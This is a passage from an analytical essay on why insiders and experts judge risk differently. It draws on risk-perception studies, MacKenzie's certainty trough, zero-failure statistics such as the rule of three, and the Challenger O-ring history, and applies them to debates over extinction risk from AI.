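Experts in different fields can also see the same hazard differently. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and more environmental risk overall. They wanted stricter environmental management and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented.

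The people in the sample were all technically trained, but they knew about different parts of the problem, so none of them was simply "the insider". An engineer may know how likely a canister of waste is to leak, while a biologist may know what the leak would do to people living nearby. Some of their differences were moral. Two scientists who agree on the probability of a leak can still disagree about whether it is acceptable to impose that risk on people without their consent.

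Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that employers mattered too, independently of discipline. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. The split between levels of government may be because the US federal government was responsible for finding somewhere to bury the waste, while a state might have the site within its borders.

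The data can't show that employers change people's minds. A chemist who worries about nuclear waste may turn down a job at a federal laboratory and take a university post, which would be self-selection again at a later stage. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to question the same scientists before and after they changed jobs. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's differences are statistically significant, but in a sample this large even small differences can be. If 1,011 people divide into two equal groups, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation is significant.

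### Promoters and Protectors

Sjöberg noticed that experts sometimes warn the public and sometimes tell it there is nothing to worry about, and that their message seems to match the role they have taken on. He calls those in the first role Protectors and those in the second Promoters. Some Protectors are doctors who want to prevent illness, and others are whistleblowers or mavericks who object to established procedures. Promoters usually have concerns beyond the risk under discussion, and often worry about the economic cost of reducing it too drastically.

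Sjöberg's example of a Promoter is Rasmussen, who lectured to the Society for Risk Analysis in 1991. Rasmussen complained that however rare experts say an event is, the public replies that this is still too often. He thought society was squandering its resources on defence against "phantom risks". Sjöberg's example of a Protector is Bolt, who wrote about earthquakes in the same year. Bolt complained that political support for earthquake safety surges after a damaging earthquake, then decays with a half-life of about a year. At that rate, about 3 per cent of the extra support would remain after five years.

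Sjöberg's data suggest why Rasmussen's audiences were so hard to calm. He had 157 people rate 43 risks. Their ratings of a risk's size closely followed its perceived probability (a correlation of 0.97), but their demand for reducing it followed the severity of the consequences (0.81) and was almost unrelated to probability (0.09). An expert who proves that an accident is very unlikely therefore says little about what these people cared about when they asked for protection. Ng's figure of one in 10 million has the same limitation for people worried about extinction, because extinction is about as severe as a consequence can be.

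Those correlations probably overstate the relationship, because Sjöberg calculated them from average ratings across the 43 risks. In the same paper, he criticises other researchers for using averages to explain how individuals perceive risk.

LeCun fits the Promoter description quite well. He reassures people about extinction and worries about regulatory capture. Marcus is harder to place because he also reassures people about extinction but warns them about almost every other AI risk.

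A more basic weakness is that the typology can be circular. If we call somebody a Promoter because he gives reassurances, then "Promoters give reassurances" is true by definition and explains nothing. To test the typology, we would have to classify people by their jobs before finding out what they think. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's comparison of employers comes closest to this, and its results are in the direction Sjöberg would expect.

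Protectors also have interests. Bolt made his complaint in a passage about earth scientists' and engineers' claims for funding. The public may overlook these interests. In another of Sjöberg's studies, on nuclear waste, people had more confidence in dissident experts than in experts from the state authorities or the industry. They may have been right to suspect the industry's experts, but a dissident's reputation can also depend on the danger being real.

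### Whether experts judge risk differently at all

The explanations so far assume that experts see risk differently from other people because they are experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies comparing the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits that affect risk judgments.

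Sex may explain some of the insiders' confidence. Women usually rate radiation risks higher than men do, and most nuclear engineers are men, so a sample of engineers would look confident even if engineering had no effect on their judgement.

But sex alone can't explain the Swedish gap. If all 137 experts were men and this fully accounted for their confidence, hardly any of the men in the public sample would have rated the risk above "very small" either. If about half of that sample were men, not much more than 50 per cent of the public could have rated the risk above "very small", but 65 per cent did. A combination of sex, education and income might still explain a good deal. The school study helps a little, because the pupils were all about the same age and differed more by line of study than by sex. But pupils on different lines may well have come from different kinds of family.

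Rowe and Wright's other finding, about accuracy, reflects how few people had checked, so it does less damage to the authority of experts than it seems to. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that only one earlier study had tested how accurately experts and lay people judged the size of risks. That study used 15 experts from a mixture of fields, and their answers were closer to the true death rates than those of the lay samples.

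Wright and his colleagues ran a larger test comparing university students with insurance underwriters, who assess risks before an insurer accepts them. They asked both groups how often people die from various conditions. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the conditions well, but they overestimated the chance of dying from a condition and underestimated the ratios between conditions. If one cause of death is 1,000 times more common than another, someone making the second error might think it only 50 times more common.

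This result is disappointing for experts, because underwriters should have had a clear advantage over the public. Insurers keep records of deaths, so a bad estimate eventually shows up as a loss. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI, so AI researchers probably don't have a larger advantage over the public in judging them than underwriters have in judging heart disease.

The underwriters are also a poor example of insider blindness, since they overestimated the danger. But they are not Promoters of what they assess, so the study tests expertise with most of the conflict of interest removed. An underwriter who underestimates a disease costs his employer money, whereas an engineer who underestimates the danger of her employer's reactor may save it money for years.

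The gap between experts and the public also varies from one hazard to another. Sjöberg mentions that the US Environmental Protection Agency found little agreement between expert and public rankings of environmental risks. In Bordeaux, hygiene and safety specialists ranked risks in nearly the same order as the public but rated them lower. Another study found that doctors and patients judged the seriousness of illnesses similarly.

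Whether radiation experts see more or less risk than the public depends on the source of the radiation. *Radiation risk perception (2014)* compares 332 Belgian experts who were regularly exposed to radiation with 1,020 members of the public. The experts saw less risk in nuclear waste and in an accident at a nuclear installation, but more in medical X-rays and natural radiation.

If self-selection had simply filled the field with people who were relaxed about radiation, the experts should have given lower ratings throughout. A better explanation may be that they knew where radiation doses come from. Natural sources and medical imaging account for most of the radiation an ordinary person receives, and nuclear waste for very little. But the pattern fits Sjöberg's Promoters just as well, because the experts gave low ratings to the risks people blame on the nuclear industry and high ratings to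 those nobody blames on it. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Ng dismisses the risk of extinction from AI but accepts that cybersecurity is a real problem. He may be sorting risks by the evidence, or he may be accepting the ones that the industry can fix while it keeps building AI.

### MacKenzie's certainty trough

Comparisons between "experts" and "the public" put the people who design a system in the same group as the people who buy it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie separated them in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how the United States developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He drew on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation technologists, military officers and defence officials. Nobody could test a missile under the conditions of a nuclear war, so its accuracy had to be partly inferred.

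In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the place where people produce knowledge about it. For missile accuracy, uncertainty was fairly high among the technologists who produced the accuracy figures and knew what had gone into them. It was lowest, forming the trough, among people who were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but had not produced them. It was highest among people alienated from the technology or committed to a rival. MacKenzie considers it too simple to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

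The people at the far end were supporters of bomber aircraft, including Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse" (2007)*, a post by a university reading group, explains that Goldwater made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his campaign. The group reasonably objects that the curve treats distance as one thing, when a person's position on it also depends on which branch of the military he belongs to, whether he is running for president and how he thinks the Cold War should be won. Goldwater was a general in the Air Force Reserve, so ignorance of military technology hardly explains his place at the far end.

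The right-hand side of the curve may therefore show little more than that people doubt a rival's claims. The left-hand side is more interesting because it contradicts the simple idea that closeness produces confidence.

Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013), in *Wrong, but Useful*, found something similar among people who build and use models of infectious disease. They drew on 24 interviews with scientists, policymakers and other users, and on documents about the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in British livestock. The modellers were well aware of how uncertain their models were, but one user spent little time on the uncertainty of the parameters because he assumed that "some sort of scientists" had checked the model before it reached him.

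The interviews also suggest why modellers' doubts get lost before they reach policymakers. Modellers feared that if they were completely open about the uncertainties, policymakers would ignore advice that the modellers thought important. One called it "very dangerous" to begin by saying that you don't believe the model. Modellers also adjusted what they said to their audience. For example, one paper claimed that its model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A report for a government department the following year, which shared an author with the paper, said that results for individual farms were too uncertain to be of much use.

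By the time such a model reaches a public inquiry, its backers can sound very sure of it. David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, invited a parliamentary inquiry to see how closely the epidemic had followed the predicted curve after the government began killing animals on farms next to infected ones. But later reconstructions found that new infections had peaked between 19 and 21 March, before this cull began, so it could not have caused the initial decline. The close fit was therefore weaker support for the policy than King suggested.

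Christley and colleagues did not measure anyone's confidence on a scale, and some of their interviews touched only briefly on modelling. Their account of the modellers' motives is still useful because it separates what insiders believe from what they say in public. An insider who knows a system's weaknesses may still give a confident reassurance because she wants her advice to count. This is one reason AI researchers could sound more confident in public than in an anonymous survey.

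### Modellers who missed faults that users could see

MacKenzie's curve encourages the idea that a technology's producers are its best judges. Myanna Lahsen tested this idea in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) by observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She concluded that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their general circulation models, the computer models that project how human emissions may change the climate.

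*Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes a passage describing these users. Most were meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado who were trained to analyse actual weather and wanted a chance to check the models. They complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". Lahsen took one user's criticism to suggest that people further from a model's development sometimes know about limitations that the modellers are unwilling, and perhaps unable, to face.

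The blog reads the passage as condemning the whole profession, which the passage doesn't support. A complaint from people who want access to a model is evidence, but it comes from one side of a dispute. Lahsen claimed only that modellers are *sometimes* less able than *some* users.

Isaac Held, a climate modeller, answered in the comments that most of his colleagues spend most of their time comparing models with observations and studying the differences. He said that some oversell their work and others are too critical of it. Models predicted that the tropical atmosphere would warm faster than the surface, but some measurements showed otherwise, and senior scientists suspected errors in the measurements. When the blog mocked them for this, Held replied that the models and observations agree during El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, although nobody tunes the models to make them agree.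 The modellers therefore had a physical reason to suspect the measurements, and the official summary still described the question as open.

Lahsen also objects that producers and users can be hard to tell apart. Many groups contribute to a climate model, and a scientist who writes the code for clouds may have to accept the ocean code without checking it. That scientist produces one part of the model and uses the rest, and so belongs at two places on MacKenzie's curve.

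Building a model can therefore show people its weak points, as MacKenzie found, but it also gives them years of work to defend. Lahsen's meteorologists knew the weather well enough to notice a model's errors, and they had not built the model. If Lahsen is right, the people to ask about a system's faults are those who know the subject and can examine the system closely, but whose careers do not depend on it.

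### A builder, a manager and a critic at an AI company

The accounts lead to different predictions about three people at the same AI company: a researcher who trains its models, a product manager who sells access to them, and a critic on the staff who thinks the company is taking too many risks.

| Account | Model builder | Product manager | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Confident before joining | Confident before joining | Uncommon, unless the company recruits people to work on safety |
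| Sjöberg's roles | Gives reassurances if the job is to advance the technology | Gives reassurances and stresses the cost of delay | Gives warnings |
| MacKenzie's trough | Aware of what the company does not know | The most confident of the three | The most doubtful of the three |
| Lahsen's criticism | May miss faults in their own work | May notice faults that the builder misses, if close enough to the system | The same, if close enough to the system |

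Nearly all the accounts predict that managers will be confident and critics worried, so observing this would not show which account is right. Builders are a better test because the predictions about them differ. Self-selection and Sjöberg's roles both suggest that builders will be confident, while MacKenzie's curve suggests that they will be less confident than the managers who depend on their work.

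Surveys of AI researchers can't settle this. Many people in Severin Field's small industry group may use models that another company built, which could put them near the bottom of MacKenzie's trough. Lahsen's difficulty also arises inside the companies that build the models, where one team may collect the training data, another train the model and a third test it. Each team has to trust the others for most of what it knows about the model.

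Another problem with applying MacKenzie's curve to AI is that it describes confidence that a technology works, not that it is safe. His technologists were uncertain whether a missile would hit its target. A builder who has watched a language model fail at simple tasks may have the same kind of doubt, and may conclude that superintelligence is far away and that extinction is nothing to worry about. A manager who is convinced that the next model will do everything the company promises has more reason to fear it. So even if the curve holds at AI companies, the people most confident that the technology works may not be the ones who think it is safe.

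## What long experience without an accident can show

The builder, the manager and the critic at an AI company share one piece of evidence, that none of its models has yet caused a catastrophe. Long records like this reassure people in every industry. The rarer the feared failure, the less reassurance such a record justifies, and for the rarest failures it justifies very little.

### The rule of three and Laplace's rule

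Suppose that a technology fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect another. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. To find the largest p that would still give a clean record a 5 per cent chance, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and the result is called the rule of three.

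The rule of three is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The true risk might be close to zero, but by the rule it could be as high as 3 per cent.

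Three per cent is the worst case in this example, not the likely risk. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.4 per cent for the hospital.

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out another estimate, now known as the rule of succession. He treated every value of p, the chance of failure on each trial, as equally likely at the start. After n trials without a failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is 1/(n + 2). For the hospital this is 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

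Both rules assume that the failure rate stays the same from one trial to the next and that the trials are independent. They also assume that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers who see a report that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

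Laplace's rule is also weak because hardly anyone is as ignorant as he assumed. No meteorite has hit any of the hospital's first 100 patients, so his rule gives a 1 per cent chance that one will hit the next. Someone who knows anything about meteorites should start from a much lower figure.

### Twenty-four shuttle flights

NASA flew 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Solving the equation exactly for 24 flights gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent per flight. The shortcut 3/n gives 12.5 per cent, which is slightly off because there were so few flights. Laplace's estimate is 1/26, or about 4 per cent.

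Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lower ones. The table shows the chance of 24 successful flights in a row under these and other failure rates.

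| Chance of loss on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 26 (Laplace's rule) | 39% |
| 11.7% (exact upper bound) | 5% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, but the record of successful flights is only 1.27 times as likely under management's estimate as under the other (0.9998/0.79). Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should have raised their confidence in management's from 50 to 56 per cent. It would have taken about 300 successful flights to favour management's estimate by 20 to 1. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 successful flights, or more than 800 years at one flight a day.

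Then NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight. A loss is 1,000 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000, so this one failure outweighed the 24 successes. Together, the 25 flights favored the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 by nearly 800 to 1. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68.

Better evidence from other rockets was available before the accident. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as the shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

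NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials' objection had some merit, since people do take more care with a crew on board. But management's figure could be right only if that extra care made each booster at least 4,000 times as reliable as a mature uncrewed rocket.

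He also noted that a system with a real chance of failing will usually have some trouble before it fails completely, and that the shuttle had shown such trouble. Anyone who counted only lost shuttles was ignoring most of the evidence from the 24 flights.

The engineers also disagreed with each other about how likely the main engines were to fail. Rocketdyne's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Management said 1 in 100,000. These estimates only partly fit MacKenzie's certainty trough. The managers, who relied on other people's figures, were the most confident, as his curve predicts. But the engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the risk more than 30 times lower than those at Marshall did.

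### A career without an accident

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster each year. An engineer who works there for 30 years has a 0.995³⁰, or about 86 per cent, chance of never seeing one. If 1,000 engineers each spend such a career at a different plant with this risk, about 860 of them will retire without having seen a disaster, and many will sincerely say that the danger is exaggerated.

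Their combined experience is much more informative. The 1,000 plants run for a total of 30,000 years and have about 150 disasters, so an insurer with all the records could estimate the rate quite well. The engineers would also learn about the danger if they talked to colleagues at plants that had disasters.

This reasoning fails if all 1,000 engineers work at the same plant. They share one 30-year record, and there is an 86 per cent chance that none of them has seen a disaster. A newcomer who asks 20 of them whether they have ever seen one gets 20 accounts of the same 30 years. Self-selection already makes agreement among experts weaker evidence than it looks, and it is weaker still when they all work on the same system.

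Systems at different sites can also share a weakness. If 50 plants use the same valve, and the valve only fails in extreme heat, then 50 clean records from mild summers are little more evidence of safety than one. The same applies to AI researchers at different companies and universities when they rely on the same few models or training methods. Extinction is the extreme case, because humanity is a single system and nobody would be left to record the failure, so everyone alive to discuss the risk has a clean record, however high the risk has been.

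### How people choose after seeing few failures

An engineer could allow for this by reasoning that 30 years is a short time, but people who learn about a risk from experience tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between paired gambles. Each student saw three of the six pairs. Half the students read a description, such as a sure loss of 3 points against a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The other half saw only two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

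The students usually stopped early, after a median of 15 presses for each pair of gambles, or about seven per button. Across the six pairs, the share of students who chose the gamble that was better on average differed by 36 percentage points between the two groups. In every pair, the difference was in the direction expected if people who learned from experience gave rare events too little weight.

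The gamble that could lose 32 points most resembles an accident. It loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss of 3. Of those who read the description, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons. Of these button-pressers, all 12 students who had met the large loss less often than its true rate took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had met it at or above that rate.

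One cause is that a small sample usually contains fewer rare events than their true rate would suggest, and 78 per cent of the students had seen the rare event less often than expected. Hertwig and colleagues also suspected that students gave more weight to recent events, because the second half of a student's presses predicted the final choice better than the first half (75 against 59 per cent). A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so people who rely on recent events will tend to neglect it.

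Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the statistical cause explains almost everything. Prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose between described gambles, holds that they give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the outcomes each student had actually seen instead of the true probabilities, and found that most choices then agreed with prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whom they asked to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this account, the button-pressers gave rare events too little weight because they had seen too few of them, not because they were biased against them.

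Barron and Ursino tested this in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) by removing the sampling error. They had 121 students in Boston choose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, after adjusting the prizes so that each student was roughly indifferent between them. Some students read a description of the gambles. Others drew every ball from two boxes of 100, one at a time, so that they saw each outcome in exactly its true proportion, and most of them kept a tally. Those who drew the balls chose the unlikely large prize 38 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who read the description.

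In Barron and Ursino's second experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15 per cent chance of losing 20. All of them saw the same results after each choice. They took the gamble 74 per cent of the time. When asked how likely the large loss was, they gave an average answer of 27 per cent, well above the true 15. That estimate implies an average loss of 5.4 points per gamble, yet most of the students preferred the gamble to the sure loss of 3.

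So sampling error is enough to produce the effect, but it probably isn't the only cause. The second experiment is small, and some people will gamble to avoid any sure loss. Barron and Ursino also cite work by Rakow and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when people watched the outcomes passively instead of choosing what to sample. Barron and Ursino don't claim to know why people's choices didn't match their estimates.

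The dispute matters less than it seems to for insiders judging the risk of a catastrophe. The experiments used events with probabilities between 2.5 and 20 per cent, which a student who keeps sampling can see in an afternoon. When a disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 200, most people have never experienced one, and sampling error alone is enough to make them too confident.

The dispute affects what would help. If insiders have merely seen too few failures, good statistics from elsewhere should correct their estimates. If Barron and Ursino are right, people can know the odds and still act as if the event won't happen. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes a study that supports this. People read that they could accept a sure loss of 1 or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they were about evenly split, but after five rounds in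 which they saw the results, they took the risk 65 per cent of the time, although they still knew the odds. Perhaps this is how an AI researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance in a survey and go back to work as usual, though choices about such small sums are weak evidence for that.

### When experience makes an expert reliable

Experience makes some experts better. The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. He and Daniel Kahneman, whose research showed how often intuition fails, expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen next and the expert has had enough practice, with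 quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, from signs they couldn't at first describe. They had seen many sick babies and soon found out each time whether they had been right. Long-range political forecasters fail the first. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

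Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and each one made him more confident in a skill he didn't have.

Expertise can be narrow even within a single job. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors may be good with unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed like this, and that people can't easily tell where their own skill ends because good and bad intuitions feel the same.

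An engineer who trains AI models gets fast, clear feedback on many things, such as whether a change to the training method lowered the error rate. Years of this should produce real skill, so LeCun's and Ng's hunches about which method will work deserve respect. But neither has had any feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Yampolskiy hasn't either, so a gut feeling that the chance is 99 per cent has no better basis than their gut feelings about the risk.

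These conditions, like the discount for insider blindness, apply only when an expert asks to be trusted, not when the expert offers arguments that other people can check. They may also explain the modest result for insurance underwriters in Wright and colleagues' study, since an underwriter may wait decades to learn whether a client died early, and then learns about only one client.

### When each model replaces the last

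The rule of three and Laplace's rule both assume a constant failure rate, but engineers spend much of their time changing that rate, often for the better. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation. Thirteen came in the first half and only three in the second, after engineers had fixed many of the early faults. Feynman accepted that this was progress but still guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds.

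AI systems change from one model to the next. Suppose a company has released ten models, each more capable than the last, and none has caused a catastrophe. If all ten had the same risk, the 95 per cent upper bound on that risk would be 26 per cent per model, and Laplace's estimate would be 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If the eleventh model is so different that the first ten provide no evidence about its risk, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, which reflects only the rule's initial assumption of ignorance.

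The record can be almost worthless even if the models are closely related. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk doubles with each model, and that the eleventh is certain to cause a catastrophe. The tenth then had a 50 per cent chance of causing one, the ninth 25 per cent, the eighth 12.5 per cent, and so on. The chance that all ten came through safely is

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × … ≈ 0.29

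So even if disaster were certain with the next model, the company would have had a 29 per cent chance of a perfect record up to now. Nobody knows whether the risk from AI grows like this, or at all. Better safety methods could make each model less dangerous than the last, as better maintenance did for the engines. The clean record is consistent with all of these possibilities, so anyone who cites it needs a separate reason to think that the next model resembles the earlier ones in the ways that affect risk.

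People don't seem to make this adjustment well. Erev calls it a puzzle that people often act as if the odds might be changing in experiments where they stay fixed, yet allow too little for change in experiments where conditions do change. AI researchers work in changing conditions, so if the laboratory findings apply to them, they will tend to rely too heavily on how earlier models behaved.

### What outsiders know

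Outsiders also know that AI has not caused a catastrophe, and that record leaves them with the same wide range of possible risks as insiders. If an insider's reassurance rests only on the clean record, it can't be stronger evidence than the record itself, which in the shuttle's case favored safety by a factor of 1.27. That is still evidence of safety, so discounting the reassurance gives a listener no reason for alarm.

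An upper bound doesn't support alarm either. Just before Challenger's last flight, the record of 24 flights could not rule out a 12 per cent risk of losing a shuttle, but that was not evidence that the risk was so high. The same flights gave the same upper bound for any event that had never happened on them, however implausible, such as a collision with an alien spacecraft. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem with drugs. Regulators tell companies to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, which can overstate their frequency.

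The experiments also point to a bias in outsiders. People who read about a rare risk tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, and most of the public learns about AI risk by reading or hearing about it. Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination to show how the two biases can lead a doctor and a parent to judge the same risk differently. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after a particular vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen such a seizure, so the doctor may give the risk too little weight while the parent gives it too much.

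The doctor and the parent can both check the number, which came from counting thousands of vaccinated children, but an insider and an outsider who disagree about extinction from AI have no such count to check.

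## How organisations come to accept warning signs

The space shuttle came back from all 24 flights before Challenger's last, but the engineers who took its boosters apart after those flights had plenty of warning. For more than four years they had been finding burnt rubber where the design allowed none, and each time the shuttle flew again.

### Damage to the O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall centre. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint and putty shielding the rings from the heat. If hot gas got past the primary ring, the secondary ring was supposed to stop it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected the gas to touch the rings at all.

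Engineers doubted the backup ring before the shuttle first flew. In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a case to simulate the pressure of a firing motor, and the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of together. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and in a January 1978 draft memo he warned of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol thought the gap would cause no serious trouble, and the design stayed the same.

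By December 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver of that requirement. Michael Weeks, who approved it, testified that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

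Meanwhile the damage was getting worse. The table gives four of the main findings and the reasons for flying again.

| Flight | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
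| 15th, January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot behind several primary rings and signs of heat on a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable", and the top-level review cited the backup ring |
| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring at a nozzle had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its secondary ring had eroded too | Marshall blamed the leak test and raised its pressure |

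The reason given after the 15th flight contradicted what NASA had written in its own paperwork for two years, that nobody could count on the backup ring. The remedy after the 17th also had a drawback, because technicians checked the seals before a flight by forcing air into the joint, which blew holes in the putty and gave the hot gas a path to the ring. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. Both organisations knew about the holes but kept the high pressure because at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

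After the 17th flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally bars flying until someone has resolved a problem or shown that it won't recur. He then waived it for each of the next six launches. He told the Commission that the 0.090-inch limit had assumed the ring would seal, and the ring on that flight hadn't. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, replied that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should have been suspect for the joints between the cases too.

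Some of Thiokol's engineers had stopped accepting the damage by then. Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, a clerk marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later said the entry was a mistake.

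### The eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. The engineers had tested how well the rubber springs back to fill a widening gap. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

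That evening Thiokol held a telephone conference with Marshall and the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, when 24 launches had succeeded without it.

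The managers also had technical arguments. Soot had got past a primary ring on an earlier flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. A ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his vote, and Thiokol recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

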